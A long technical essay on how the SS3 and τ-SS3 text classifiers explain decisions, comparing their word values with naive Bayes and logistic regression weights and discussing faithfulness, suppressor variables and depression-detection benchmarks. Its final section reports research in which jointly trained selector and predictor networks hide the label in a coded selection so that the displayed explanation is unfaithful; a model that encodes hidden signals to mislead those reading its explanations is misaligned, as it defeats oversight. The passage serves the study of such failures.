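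The PySS3 tutorial *Getting the text fragments involved in the classification decision* applies the function to the abstract of a study on psychotherapy for depression. The model, trained on tweets about eight topics, labels the abstract as health. With the default settings, the function returns 17 fragments. The first is the study's title, "Effects of intensive short-term dynamic psychotherapy on social cognition in major depression", with a value of 0.68. Most readers would conclude that the model had recognised "psychotherapy" and "major depression".

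The same tutorial also gives the values of the parts of the title:

| Part of the title | Value for health |
|---|---|
| "Effects of" | 0.344 |
| "intensive short-term dynamic psychotherapy" | 0.108 |
| "on social cognition" | 0.025 |
| "in major depression" | 0.202 |
| Total | 0.679 |

"Effects of" supplies half the total and more than three times as much as the part containing "psychotherapy". Perhaps many of the health tweets linked to articles with titles like this. When the tutorial sets the number of neighbouring words to zero, the three highest-scoring fragments are "Effects of", "total" and "psychiatric". Neighbouring words make the fragments easier to read, but they also put sensible words next to the ones SS3 actually counted.

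The number of neighbours also changes which fragment comes first, because a merged fragment gets the combined value of everything inside it:

| Neighbours on each side | Highest fragment | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Effects of" | 0.34 |
| 1 | "were diagnosed with depression. We" | 0.47 |
| 2 | A passage on social cognition in psychiatric disorders | 0.60 |
| 3 | The title | 0.68 |
| 5 | Two long sentences of statistical results | 1.37 |

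Every row has the same classifier, document and label. Anyone who uses the list to find out what the model relies on should start with zero neighbours and add context afterwards.

The function also returns fragments for categories unrelated to the document. For the sports category, it returns passages containing the word "score", with a highest value of 0.08. That is well above the cut-off of 0.01, so a list of fragments is not by itself evidence that the label is right. The user has to compare the values with those for other categories.

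### Sequences of words

In the tutorial, the model treats "Effects of" as one unit because it had learned sequences of up to three words. Burdisso, Errecalde and Montes-y-Gómez (2019) added this ability to SS3 in *τ-SS3* because SS3 ignores word order. In their example, SS3 labels a text about technology as sports because it scores each word in "machine learning" and "video game" separately.

During training, τ-SS3 counts every sequence of neighbouring words up to a maximum length. It stores the counts for each category in a prefix tree, where every path from the root spells out a sequence. For instance, "machine" branches from the root, "learning" branches from "machine", and the number stored at "learning" is how often "machine learning" has occurred. Sequences with the same beginning share a path, which saves space.

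In the paper's example, τ-SS3 processes the phrase "Mobile APIs, for mobile developers". The first two words add "mobile", "APIs" and "mobile APIs" to the tree. The comma ends all open sequences, so τ-SS3 never records "APIs for". The rest of the phrase raises the count of "mobile" to 2 and adds "for", "developers", "for mobile", "mobile developers" and "for mobile developers".

The value of a sequence comes from the same three factors as the value of a word, with one change to the local value. τ-SS3 divides the count of a sequence by the highest count among sequences of the same length:

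lv = (count of the sequence in the category ÷ highest count of any sequence of that length in the category)^σ

Without this change, longer sequences would get very low values, because any particular pair of words is much rarer than a common single word. Suppose "machine learning" occurs 400 times, the most frequent pair 1,600 times and the most frequent word 10,000 times. With σ at 0.5, the local value is 0.50 when τ-SS3 compares the pair with other pairs, but would be 0.20 if it compared the pair with single words. The change also means that equal values no longer represent equal amounts of evidence, since a single word would need 2,500 occurrences to reach 0.50.

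To classify a sentence, τ-SS3 starts at the first word and follows each category's tree as long as the next word continues a known sequence. Of the sequences it finds, including the single word, it selects the one with the highest global value in any category. It adds that sequence's confidence vector to the sentence and continues after its last word. In "Machine learning is being widely used", it selects "machine learning", which has a value of 0.23 for technology in the paper's example, and continues from "is".

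This procedure has two side effects that the paper doesn't discuss. First, τ-SS3 never goes back, so if it has selected "video game" in "video game design", it moves on to "design" and never evaluates "game design", even if that pair has a higher value. Second, the value of a sequence replaces the values of its words instead of being added to them. Suppose "kill" has a value of 0.3 for depression, "myself" 0.2 and "kill myself" 0.4. τ-SS3 selects the pair because 0.4 is higher than the 0.3 for "kill" alone. Recognising the more alarming phrase would then lower the sentence's total to 0.4, from the 0.5 that SS3 would have given it.

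The clearest gain is in the display. In post 60 of subject 9579, τ-SS3 shades "kill myself" as one unit, as a reader would understand it. It also highlights "I was feeling", a phrase that could introduce almost any emotion. Burdisso and colleagues conclude that the new explanations are richer, but they illustrated this with a single post and did not test whether readers understand the decisions better.

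To measure the effect on predictions, they ran τ-SS3 on three eRisk tasks, using the same settings as for SS3, addition at every level and the simplest policy. The main measure, ERDE, is an average cost per user, so lower is better. A missed case costs 1. A false alarm costs much less, 0.129 in the 2017 task. A correct flag after k posts has this cost:

cost = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k − o))

Here o is a deadline. With a deadline of 50 posts, a correct flag costs almost nothing after 45 posts, 0.5 after 50 and almost 1 after 55. ERDE5 and ERDE50 use deadlines of 5 and 50 posts:

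| Task | ERDE5, SS3 | ERDE5, τ-SS3 | ERDE50, SS3 | ERDE50, τ-SS3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, 2017 | 12.6% | 12.6% | 8.12% | 7.70% |
| Depression, 2018 | 9.54% | 9.48% | 6.35% | 6.17% |
| Anorexia, 2018 | 11.56% | 11.31% | 6.69% | 6.26% |

τ-SS3 had the best ERDE50 in both depression tasks. In the anorexia task it came second to a neural network, which scored 5.96 per cent. It did better than SS3 in five of the six comparisons and tied in the sixth, but the differences are small, and Burdisso and colleagues themselves describe them as not significant. They also tried maximum lengths from 2 to 10 words and kept 3 because it performed best. They don't say whether they compared these lengths on the test users. If they did, part of the improvement may come from that choice.

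On the 2017 task, τ-SS3 raised recall from 0.63 to 0.77, while precision went from 0.44 to 0.43. It found 40 of the 52 depressed users in the test data instead of 33, but also raised about 11 more false alarms. If all seven additional depressed users had been flagged within their first 50 posts, ERDE50 would have fallen by about 1.4 percentage points. It fell by 0.42, which suggests that several were flagged later.

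Rare sequences remain a problem. To save memory, Burdisso and colleagues deleted every entry with a count of 10 or less after each million words of training text. This removes many accidental sequences, but it can also remove useful ones. A phrase that occurs eight times in every million words would be deleted each time, and its count would restart from zero, however much text the model processed.

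τ-SS3 also cannot connect words that are far apart. It can learn "not depressed" or "never been depressed" as a unit if the phrase occurs often enough. In "I don't think I'm depressed", however, "don't" and "depressed" are too far apart for a three-word sequence, so "depressed" still counts as it would in a plain statement. Nor can τ-SS3 skip words, which means that "machine learning" does not match "machine and deep learning".

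Some bag-of-words classifiers add a prefix to negated words, which would capture negation across longer distances. SS3 does not restrict how developers prepare the text, so they could combine these prefixes with τ-SS3, but the prefixed form of "depressed" would need to appear often enough in the training documents for its value to be meaningful.

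## How do these values differ from the word weights of naive Bayes and logistic regression?

Naive Bayes and logistic regression were used to add up evidence word by word long before SS3. Their word weights measure how far each word shifts the odds between two categories, but an SS3 confidence value has no such fixed meaning.

### Weights of evidence

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. New evidence multiplies the odds by a ratio: how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

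final log-odds = initial log-odds + weight of evidence

Alan Turing used these weights for codebreaking in the early 1940s. His main statistical assistant, I. J. Good, recalls in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979) that Turing measured them in bans, named after the town of Banbury, whose printers supplied the record sheets. One ban is a tenfold change in the odds. A deciban, a tenth of a ban, multiplies the odds by about 5/4, which Good considered roughly the smallest change a person can perceive.

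Good's *Weight of Evidence* gives the example of a die that is either fair or loaded to land on six a third of the time. A six is twice as probable with the loaded die, so it adds about 3 decibans of evidence that the die is loaded. Any other result is 4/5 as probable, so it subtracts about 1. Three sixes in ten throws therefore add up to about 2 decibans, or odds of roughly 1.7 to 1 that the die is loaded if both possibilities were equally likely at the start. The weights can be added only because the throws are independent.

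Mosteller and Wallace did the same with words in *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (1963). Either Alexander Hamilton or James Madison wrote the twelve disputed Federalist Papers, part of a series of anonymous essays in favour of the US Constitution. The best single clue was "upon", which Hamilton used about 3 times per thousand words and Madison about once per six thousand. Each "upon" multiplies the odds for Hamilton by 18, adding 2.89 to the natural log-odds. A 2,000-word essay by Hamilton should contain about six, so finding none is evidence for Madison, with odds of almost 300 to 1 under the simpler of their two models. After adding up the evidence from 30 words, they attributed all twelve papers to Madison, with some doubt about one.

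Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, applied the idea to email. His filter estimates for each word the probability that an email containing it is spam, based on about 4,000 spam emails and 4,000 legitimate ones. It then picks the fifteen words in a new email whose probabilities (p) are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

probability of spam = product of all p ÷ (product of all p + product of all (1 − p))

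This is equivalent to adding up each word's log-odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)). The table shows five of the fifteen words from a spam email Graham received:

| Word | Probability of spam | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| "madam" | 0.99 | +4.60 |
| "republic" | 0.99 | +4.60 |
| "investment" | 0.86 | +1.79 |
| "very" | 0.15 | −1.75 |
| "shortest" | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| All fifteen words | 0.90 | +2.23 |

The probability would have been 0.09 without "madam" and with no other word in its place. "Madam" had such a large effect because it never occurred in Graham's legitimate email. Spam beginning "Dear Sir or Madam" wasn't very common, but a word's value depends on how often it occurs in spam relative to legitimate email. "ff0000", the code for bright red text, also indicated spam as strongly as any pornographic term.

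### Three values from the same counts

Naive Bayes calculates the log-odds of category A against category B from word frequencies:

log-odds = log(P(A) ÷ P(B)) + sum of count × log(P(word | A) ÷ P(word | B))

P(A) is the share of training documents in category A, and P(word | A) is the word's share of all words in category A. The count is the number of times the word occurs in the document being classified. Each occurrence therefore adds the logarithm of a ratio of two frequencies, which is a weight of evidence in Good's sense.

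Logistic regression also adds up contributions to the log-odds:

log-odds = intercept + sum of coefficient × feature value

The feature value might be the word's count, or 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. It is often a TF-IDF value, which is higher for words that are frequent in the document and lower for words that occur in many documents. A display should show the product of the coefficient and the feature value, not the coefficient alone, because a word with a coefficient of 5 and a feature value of 0.02 contributes only 0.1.

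The coefficients don't come directly from frequencies. A program searches for the set of coefficients that works best on all the training documents together. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, an audit of a dataset of real and fake news, describes the usual version, which minimises this quantity:

½ × sum of squared coefficients + C × sum of log(1 + e^(−y × log-odds))

The second sum runs over the training documents, with y equal to +1 for documents in category A and −1 for the others. It is small when the model gives the correct labels high probabilities. The first part is a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero, and a smaller C makes the penalty stronger.

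Suppose the three methods are trained on 100 posts about food and 100 about technology. Each category contains 10,000 words, including 500 occurrences of "the", its most frequent word. The words in the table occur at most once per post. SS3 uses the printed equations with σ = 0.5 and λ = ρ = 1, and naive Bayes adds one to every count. Each word's logistic regression coefficient comes from a model with that word as its only feature.

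| Word | Food posts | Technology posts | SS3 value for food | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression, no penalty | Logistic regression, C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bread" | 40 | 5 | 0.28 | 1.92 | 2.54 | 2.08 |
| "good" | 80 | 78 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| "sourdough" | 5 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.79 | infinite | 1.19 |

The naive Bayes value for "bread" is in natural log-odds. Each occurrence of the word multiplies the odds of food by 6.8, or about 8 decibans, and a missing word contributes nothing. The logistic regression values have the same unit but compare a post that contains the word with one that doesn't. Without the penalty, "bread" multiplies the odds by 12.7, because the model also treats the word's absence as evidence for technology and includes that evidence in the intercept.

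The SS3 value of 0.28 has no unit, and changing σ would change it even with the same evidence. As with "of" in the earlier example, the printed equations give "good" a higher value than "bread", even though "good" barely distinguishes the categories.

Log-odds can overrate rare words. "Sourdough" occurs only five times, but its naive Bayes value is almost as high as that of "bread". Its logistic regression coefficient would grow without limit if there were no penalty, because every post containing the word is about food. In naive Bayes, adding more than one to each count has a similar effect to the penalty. Mosteller and Wallace's preferred assumptions amounted to adding about ten occurrences of each word to both authors' counts. Doing the same here would lower "sourdough" from 1.79 to 0.41 but "bread" only from 1.92 to 1.20. SS3 doesn't need this correction for "sourdough" because it gives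 rare words low values from the start.

### Do frequent words overshadow important ones?

Burdisso and colleagues describe naive Bayes as a special case of the SS3 framework, in which a word's value is log P(word | category) and the summary operator is addition. This is true only of the framework in its broadest sense, where any function can supply the word values. The SS3 formula gives values between 0 and 1, while the logarithm of a probability is never positive. Naive Bayes also has a starting score that doesn't belong to any word.

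They argue that this special case explains its decisions poorly. The logarithms are very similar for all words, and frequent but unimportant words such as stop words overshadow the important ones. Within a single category they are right, as the first column of numbers shows:

| Word | log P(word given food) | log P(word given technology) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | −3.00 | −3.00 | 0.00 |
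| "good" | −4.83 | −4.85 | 0.03 |
| "bread" | −5.52 | −7.60 | 2.08 |

Colouring words by the food column alone would highlight "the" and leave "bread" pale. But naive Bayes chooses the category with the higher total, so a word affects the decision through the difference between the columns. Colouring by that difference, shown in the last column, would highlight "bread" and leave "the" pale. The objection therefore applies to colouring words by their values for one category, and using their log-odds instead largely removes it.

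Frequent words can still have a large effect because their values add up over many occurrences. With the smoothed values from the earlier table, about 77 occurrences of "good" would outweigh one "bread", which is quite possible in a history of several hundred posts. This effect is sometimes useful. In the Federalist study, the group of words that contributed most was "to", "this", "there", "on", "of", "by", "an" and "also". Mosteller and Wallace were surprised by how well these words worked. They had chosen the words because an author's use of them hardly depends on the topic, whereas a word like "war" mostly reflects the essay's topic.

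Log-odds are harder to display when there are more than two categories. In the earlier SS3 example, "bread" occurred 2,500 times in food, 4 times in tech and 25 times in business. If the three categories contain equally many words, its log-odds in naive Bayes are 6.2 for food against tech but 4.6 for food against business, so the display has to be labelled with the comparison it shows. SS3 gives each word one value per category, which is simpler to colour.

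### Scores and probabilities

Graham preferred probabilities to the scores that other spam filters assigned, because "no one knows what" a score means. The same objection applies to SS3. Its word values run from 0 to 1, as probabilities do, but a word's values across categories don't have to add up to 1. In one of Burdisso and colleagues' illustrations, "apple" has values of 0.8 for technology, 0.75 for food and 0.4 for business, which add up to 1.95. The values of "the" add up to zero.

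A model's probabilities are calibrated if they match actual frequencies. For example, about 80 per cent of the documents given an 80 per cent probability of being about food should be about food. The SS3 formula is not designed for calibration. Logistic regression comes closer because it is trained to fit its probabilities to the labels. In the model without a penalty, a post containing "bread" gets a probability of 0.89, which equals the share of such posts that are about food (40 of 45).

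A model calibrated on its training data can be poorly calibrated on new data. Verma trained a logistic regression model on some news topics and tested it on others. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.99 to 0.81. When Verma restored the original proportion of fake news in the test articles, the score was 0.94. Most of the fall therefore came from the change in proportion, which the decision threshold no longer suited.

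Graham's numbers aren't pure probabilities either. He doubled the counts of words in legitimate email to avoid losing any of it. By trial and error, he chose 0.01 for words found only in legitimate email, 0.99 for words found only in spam, and 0.4 for words the filter had never seen.

Document length affects each method differently. Suppose a post contains "bread" once and no other informative word, and someone duplicates the text. The SS3 total for food doubles from 0.28 to 0.56. Because the total grows with length, a margin of 0.5 is weak evidence from a history of 600 posts but could be strong evidence from a single sentence. In naive Bayes the log-odds also double, which raises the probability of food from 0.87 to 0.98 even though the repeated text adds no information.

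Logistic regression gives the same answer as before if its features only record whether a word is present. Developers often scale each document's TF-IDF values to a common overall size. Verma did this because the real and fake articles differed in average length. Moreo Fernández, Esuli and Sebastiani point out in *Learning to Weight for Text Classification* that the scaling doesn't exactly cancel the doubling if the features use the logarithm of the counts, as Verma's do.

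### Counting the same evidence twice

Naive Bayes assumes that, within a category, the presence of one word doesn't make any other word more likely. This assumption is often false for real text. *Common TF-IDF variants arise as key components in the test statistic* gives the example that a document containing "Socrates" is more likely to contain "Plato" as well.

Graham's spam filter has the same problem. In his data, an email containing "sex" has a 0.97 probability of being spam, and one containing "sexy" has a 0.99 probability. He calculates 0.9997 for an email containing both, which is correct if the words occur independently. But if every email with "sexy" also contained "sex", then "sex" would add no evidence, and the correct probability would be 0.99, which is odds of 99 to 1 instead of about 3,200 to 1.

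This can change a post's label. Suppose "olive" and "oil" each occur in 40 food posts and 5 technology posts, always together. Once one word is known to be present, the other adds no information, but naive Bayes still adds 1.92 for each, or 3.84 in total. If a post with both words also contains "battery", which contributes −3, the total is +0.84 and the label is food. Counting the pair once would give −1.08 and the label technology.

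SS3 makes the same mistake because it values each word separately and adds the results. It would give the pair 0.56 for food instead of 0.28. τ-SS3 avoids this when it recognises "olive oil" as a sequence, but not when related words are far apart, such as "Socrates" in one sentence and "Plato" in the next.

Logistic regression fits the coefficients jointly, so it can take the overlap into account. Without a penalty, the coefficients of "olive" and "oil" must add up to 2.54, the value either would have alone. The data can't determine how to divide this total, because coefficients of 2.54 and 0 make the same predictions as 10 and −7.46. The penalty favours an equal split, and with C = 1 each word gets about 1.14. The prediction is sensible, but a reader might conclude from the lower number that "oil" is a weak sign of food, although on its own it would have had a coefficient of 2.08 with the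 same penalty.

Repetitions of one word also overlap, because a writer who has used an unusual word once is likely to use it again. *Common TF-IDF variants arise as key components in the test statistic* (2026) relates this tendency, called burstiness, to common ways of weighting words. Mosteller and Wallace compared a model that ignores burstiness with one that allows for it. The word "according" was unusually frequent in one of Madison's papers, and it contributed −9.52 to the log-odds under the first model but only −2.48 under the second. SS3 adds a word's full value at every repetition. Verma's features use 1 plus the logarithm of the count, so before scaling for document length, five occurrences count 2.6 times as much as one.

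The size of the error depends on the words. Mosteller and Wallace estimated that the log-odds should be reduced by about 9 per cent to account for correlations between the words they used. Words about a shared topic probably need a larger correction than words like "of" and "by".

### Words with weight but no association

Joint fitting has its own drawback, because it can give a large coefficient to a word that is equally common in both categories. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. It doesn't predict the category by itself, but it helps the model remove noise from another feature.

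Suppose depressed users write "blue" when they feel sad, and all users write it when they discuss decorating, where they also mention "paint". The training data consist of 100 posts:

| Posts | "blue" | "paint" | "blue" minus "paint" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 by depressed users, about mood | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 25 by depressed users, about mood and decorating | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 by other users, about neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
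| 25 by other users, about decorating | 1 | 1 | 0 |

"Paint" occurs in half the posts of each group, so it isn't associated with depression. If both groups wrote the same number of words, naive Bayes gives it a contribution of zero, and SS3 is designed to do much the same. Neither can then distinguish the sad post with one "blue" from the decorating post with one "blue" and one "paint". But subtracting the count of "paint" from the count of "blue" separates the groups perfectly. *cc-Shapley* (2026) makes the general point that variables can together carry information that none of them carries alone.

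Logistic regression finds this solution, with coefficients of about +3.9 for "blue" and −2.9 for "paint" when C = 1. A psychologist who saw "paint" highlighted in a strong colour would naturally conclude that depressed users mention paint less often, which is false. The coefficient still describes the model correctly, since deleting "paint" from the decorating post would change its label to depressed.

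*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) raised this problem for brain recordings. In its simplest example, one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and a second records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, which gives both channels equally strong weights. In another example, the best classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. Including the uninformative channel improves the classifier, raising the correlation with the correct label from 0.83 to 0.92.

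Post-hoc methods have the same problem. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for the output of common methods in a two-feature case of this kind, and found that both LIME and SHAP give importance to the suppressor. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, extend the criticism to linear models that researchers consider inherently interpretable. They warn that experts may reject a sound model because it relies on a feature they know to be irrelevant. Their example is a disease linked to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure changes with age, a good model may need to include age to adjust for this.

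It is unclear how often this happens with words. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concludes that the practical effect is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between fields. Wilming and colleagues also don't expect real suppressors to be perfectly unrelated to the category. A word that is slightly more common among depressed users could still get a negative coefficient, and its colour would indicate the wrong category.

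A simple check is to show each word's contribution beside how often the word occurs in each category. Haufe, Meinecke and their co-authors propose a more formal check, which replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, a measure of how much they rise and fall together. For the rule "blue" minus "paint", the covariance is 0.25 for "blue" and exactly zero for "paint". For the logistic regression model, whose penalty keeps the two coefficients from cancelling completely, it is 1.23 for "blue" and 0.26 for "paint". Covariances show which words vary with the model's output, but unlike the contributions, they don't add up to the score, so they can't replace the contributions in explaining how the model reached its decision.

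## Is the explanation faithful because the model is simple?

When SS3 adds up its word values, deleting one occurrence of a word lowers each category's score by exactly the word's value for that category:

score without the word = score − confidence value of the word

If "bread" has a value of 0.50 for food, deleting one "bread" from a recipe lowers its food score by 0.50, whatever else the recipe contains. Deleting ten words lowers the score by the sum of their values, regardless of the order of deletion.

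Rudin objects to post-hoc explanations because of the second model behind them. The case for trusting a simple model like SS3 is that it doesn't need one, and post-hoc methods would arrive at the same numbers anyway. SHAP, for example, averages a word's effect over every order of the words, but SS3 adds up the words' values, so the order makes no difference. If SHAP starts from an empty text, the average is the word's value.

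### A claim that needs checking

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg warn against accepting Rudin's argument uncritically. They call inherent interpretability "a claim until proven otherwise" and argue that models called inherently interpretable should have to pass the same tests as post-hoc methods.

Attention is a set of weights that a neural network assigns to the words it processes. Some researchers considered these weights an inherent explanation because the network uses them. Wiegreffe and Pinter later trained networks that mimicked an original network's predictions but gave different explanations. A number can therefore be part of the computation and still be a poor guide to why the network made its prediction.

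Jacovi and Goldberg also say that coloured words can be faithful under the assumption that each part of the text contributes independently of the others, though they don't endorse this assumption for language models in general. An additive word classifier satisfies it by design, but only for each category's score. Users usually want to know why the classifier chose a label, which also depends on the scores of the other categories.

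### Explaining a score or a decision

Suppose SS3 classifies a text into technology, business, travel or food, and only three of its words have any value. None of them counts towards travel or food:

| Word | Technology | Business | Technology minus business | Scores without the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.4 and 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 0.7 and 0.7 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.9 and 0.5 |
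| Total | 1.0 | 0.7 | +0.3 | |

The classifier scores technology 0.3 above business. A display that colours words by their value for technology makes word A twice as dark as word B. But deleting A leaves the label unchanged, while deleting B produces a tie. A matters less to the choice because it supports business almost as much as technology. Word C gets a faint technology colour even though it supports business more, and deleting it would widen technology's lead to 0.4.

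Each colour in this display correctly shows how much the technology score would fall if the word were deleted. The display misleads only readers who think it shows why SS3 chose technology over business, but most people would read it that way.

The printed SS3 equations allow words like A once there are four categories. For example, when λ = ρ = 1, a word with local values of 0.30, 0.25, 0 and 0 gets global values of 0.20 and 0.16 in its two strongest categories.

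### Showing differences between categories

A better explanation of the choice would colour each word by its value for the winning category minus its value for the closest rival. In the example, these differences add up to the margin of 0.3, and deleting a word changes the margin by exactly that word's difference. The display would need one colour for words that favour the winner and another for words that favour the rival. B would be the darkest word, and C would appear in the rival's colour.

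Suppose a developer raised every word's value by 0.1 in all four categories. Each text's four totals would rise by the same amount, so its label wouldn't change, but a display of plain values would now colour "the" and "of". The differences between categories would stay the same. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, researchers often assume that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. Plain values fail that test here. Differences aren't perfect either, because doubling all the values would double the differences without changing any label, so only their relative sizes are informative about the choice.

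With two categories, each word has one difference between its confidence values. With four, it has three, one between the winning category and each of the others, and with the eight topics in PySS3's tutorial it has seven. To compare every pair of those eight topics, a user would need 28 differences per word.

Averaging over the rival classes would give one number per word again, but it can give the wrong answer. In the example, A would get 0.6 − 0.5 ÷ 3, or 0.43, and B would get 0.30. A would again be the darkest word, because the average gives travel and food, which had no chance of being predicted, as much weight as business.

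Comparing the winning category only with its closest rival also gives one number per word, but it can hide a word that keeps a third category from winning. Suppose technology scores 1.0, business 0.7 and food 0.65, and one word adds 0.4 to technology's score, 0.4 to business's and nothing to food's. The word contributes equally to technology and business, so the difference is zero and it gets no colour. Without it, technology would fall to 0.6 and food would win.

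Plain values are still useful for other purposes. A is faint in the comparison with business, but it supplies most of the evidence that the text isn't about travel or food. Someone searching a long document for passages about technology would want to see it. A reasonable compromise is to show the comparison with the closest rival first and let the user switch to another category or to plain values.

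### Other gaps between the display and the decision

In their paper on PySS3, Burdisso and colleagues describe the display as giving "post-hoc explanations". The description fits because, although SS3 uses the word values to classify the text, the program draws the display afterwards and somebody has to choose what it shows.

The depression classifier has only two categories, so showing the difference between their values would take little extra work. Burdisso and colleagues instead colour the posts of subject 9579 only by their value for depression, although SS3 compares two totals to decide whether to flag the user. A post that adds 3 to the depression total and 5 to the other would therefore look darker than a post that adds 1 and 0, even though the first makes a flag less likely and the second makes it more likely. At the level of words, the main problem is that a word that counts strongly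 towards "not depressed" is left uncoloured, just like a word with no value at all.

SS3 flagged subject 9579 after the 66th post, so later posts cannot have contributed to the decision. A display of the whole history should leave those posts uncoloured or mark where the flag occurred. Deleting an earlier, darkly coloured post might only delay the flag, so anyone explaining the decision has to specify whether they are explaining why SS3 flagged the user at all or why it did so after 66 posts.

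The deletion rule also depends on the summary operator. This table shows the technology score for words A, B and C under three operators:

| Operator | All three words | Without A | Without B | Without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Maximum | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

With the maximum, deleting A lowers the score by only half of A's value, because B becomes the new maximum. Deleting B or C has no effect. With the average, deleting B or C raises the score, even though both have positive values for technology.

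Averaging the word values within each sentence, then averaging the sentence scores, can rank the categories differently from adding up all the word values, because it gives more weight to words in short sentences. A word with a value of 0.3 adds 0.1 to the score of a three-word sentence but only 0.01 to that of a thirty-word sentence, yet both occurrences get the same colour.

PySS3's documentation includes an example of a custom operator that keeps the first vector in a list and discards the rest. The example is only meant to show the syntax, but if someone used it to combine words, a sentence's score would depend only on its first word. The other words would keep their confidence values, and so presumably their colours.

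The growth-rate rule requires a ratio above 4 within one chunk of posts, so the effect of deleting a word depends on the chunk's other words and no fixed value per word can describe it. Suppose a chunk adds 0.30 for "depressed" and 0.10 for "not depressed", a ratio of 3. Deleting a word worth 0.05 for "not depressed" raises the ratio to 6 and triggers a flag. If the chunk had added 30 and 10, the same deletion would have raised the ratio to only 3.02. The algorithm that Burdisso and colleagues published returns "positive" whether this rule or the comparison of totals triggered the flag, so a developer who wants to display the right evidence has to record which one did.

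SS3 ignores words with values below the minimum-value setting α when it classifies a text, so a display that still colours them shows evidence the classifier didn't use. PySS3's guide describes α as a threshold on the global value, while the package's reference pages describe it as a threshold on the confidence value, which can be different. The setting can also change how much a word affects the margin. If α is 0.1 and the program applies it to each category separately, a word with values of 0.12 for depression and 0.09 for the other category counts as 0.12 and 0, so it contributes 0.12 to the margin instead of 0.03.

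A list of text fragments can leave out evidence that contributed to the classification. PySS3's function for extracting fragments has its own cut-off, 0.01 by default, which doesn't affect the classification. If α is 0, a thousand words worth 0.005 each would add 5 to a user's total, but none of them would qualify for the list on its own. The depressed users in the test data wrote nearly 10,000 words each on average, so many small values could add up to a large total.

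τ-SS3 breaks the deletion rule even with addition, because a deletion can change how it groups the remaining words into sequences. Take the earlier invented values of 0.3 for "kill", 0.2 for "myself" and 0.4 for "kill myself". If someone deletes "myself", τ-SS3 counts "kill" separately and the total falls by 0.1. Deleting "kill" lowers it by 0.2, and deleting both lowers it by 0.4. No division of the 0.4 between the two words fits all three results, so shading the phrase as one unit is the right choice.

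### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues divide faithfulness into two conditions. Agreement means the explanation predicts, within a stated tolerance, how the output will change when someone alters the input or an internal value. Validity means the model was trained on such alterations, so its response to them is meaningful.

When a classifier adds up word values to get a score, removing a word lowers the score by exactly that word's value. If the classifier used the maximum operator instead, removing word A, which has a value of 0.6, would lower the score by 0.3, so the predicted drop would be wrong by 0.3.

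With logistic regression, a word's contribution can also differ from the change in score when the word is deleted, if the developer scales each text's features to a common overall size. Suppose a text consists of two words with equal TF-IDF values and coefficients of 2 and 1. Scaling gives each word a feature value of 0.71, so they contribute 1.41 and 0.71, and the score without the intercept is 2.12. Deleting the second word raises the first word's feature value to 1, which makes the score 2.00. The score therefore falls by only 0.12, although the deleted word contributed 0.71.

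The validity condition addresses a weakness of neural networks. Some post-hoc methods replace a word with zeros or a random token, and a network not trained on such texts may respond in ways that have little to do with the word's role. Madsen and colleagues therefore trained Steerling-8B on texts with masked words.

Nobody trains SS3 on texts with missing words, so it doesn't literally meet this condition, but the worry behind the condition hardly applies to it. When a word is deleted, SS3 gives every remaining word the same value as before, so the result is just a shorter text. A made-up word has a value of zero in every category, so replacing a word with nonsense has the same effect as deleting it.

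τ-SS3 does have a validity problem. Deleting "is" from "the machine is learning" creates the phrase "machine learning", which has a value of 0.23 for technology in the example by Burdisso and colleagues. The technology score could rise because of a phrase the writer never used. A tester can avoid this by replacing the word with a comma, because τ-SS3 doesn't learn sequences that cross punctuation. Replacing a whole selected sequence with a comma lowers the total by exactly that sequence's value, which restores the deletion rule for sequences.

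Madsen and colleagues' full definition of inherent interpretability also requires the explanation to account for a minimum share of the prediction and to report the remainder. SS3 meets this requirement well because, with addition, its scores consist entirely of word values. Naive Bayes, by contrast, has a starting score, and Steerling-8B has a part that no named concept covers.

### Neural models with built-in explanations

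Researchers have also built neural models that produce an explanation as part of making a prediction, but two studies show how these explanations can be unfaithful.

Holvoet (2025), in *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, tested select-then-predict models, in which one network (the selector) picks out a small part of the text and another (the predictor) chooses the label from that part alone, so the selected words serve as the explanation. However, the selector processes the whole text, so it could determine the label itself and pass it on in code, for instance by selecting commas for one label and full stops for the other. The two networks could learn such a code because they are trained together.

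Holvoet used a fact-checking task where the model decides whether a document supports or refutes a claim. A model trained on the documents alone got 53 per cent of the validation examples right, which is close to guesswork. Holvoet then penalised the selector for choosing words from the claim. The best resulting models chose no words from the claim but still got 82 per cent right. A separate model trained on complete texts got only 49 per cent right when given the same selections. The selections must have contained a signal that only their own predictor had learned to use.

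Holvoet's penalty pushed the models towards this behaviour, so the experiment proves only that they can hide the label in the selection. The best models trained without the penalty chose at least 90 per cent of the claim, and when given their selections, the separate model did almost as well. But the result depended on the random starting point of the training. Some models trained without the penalty chose only 2 to 4 per cent of the claim and still got 85 or 86 per cent right, so the problem can also arise without it.

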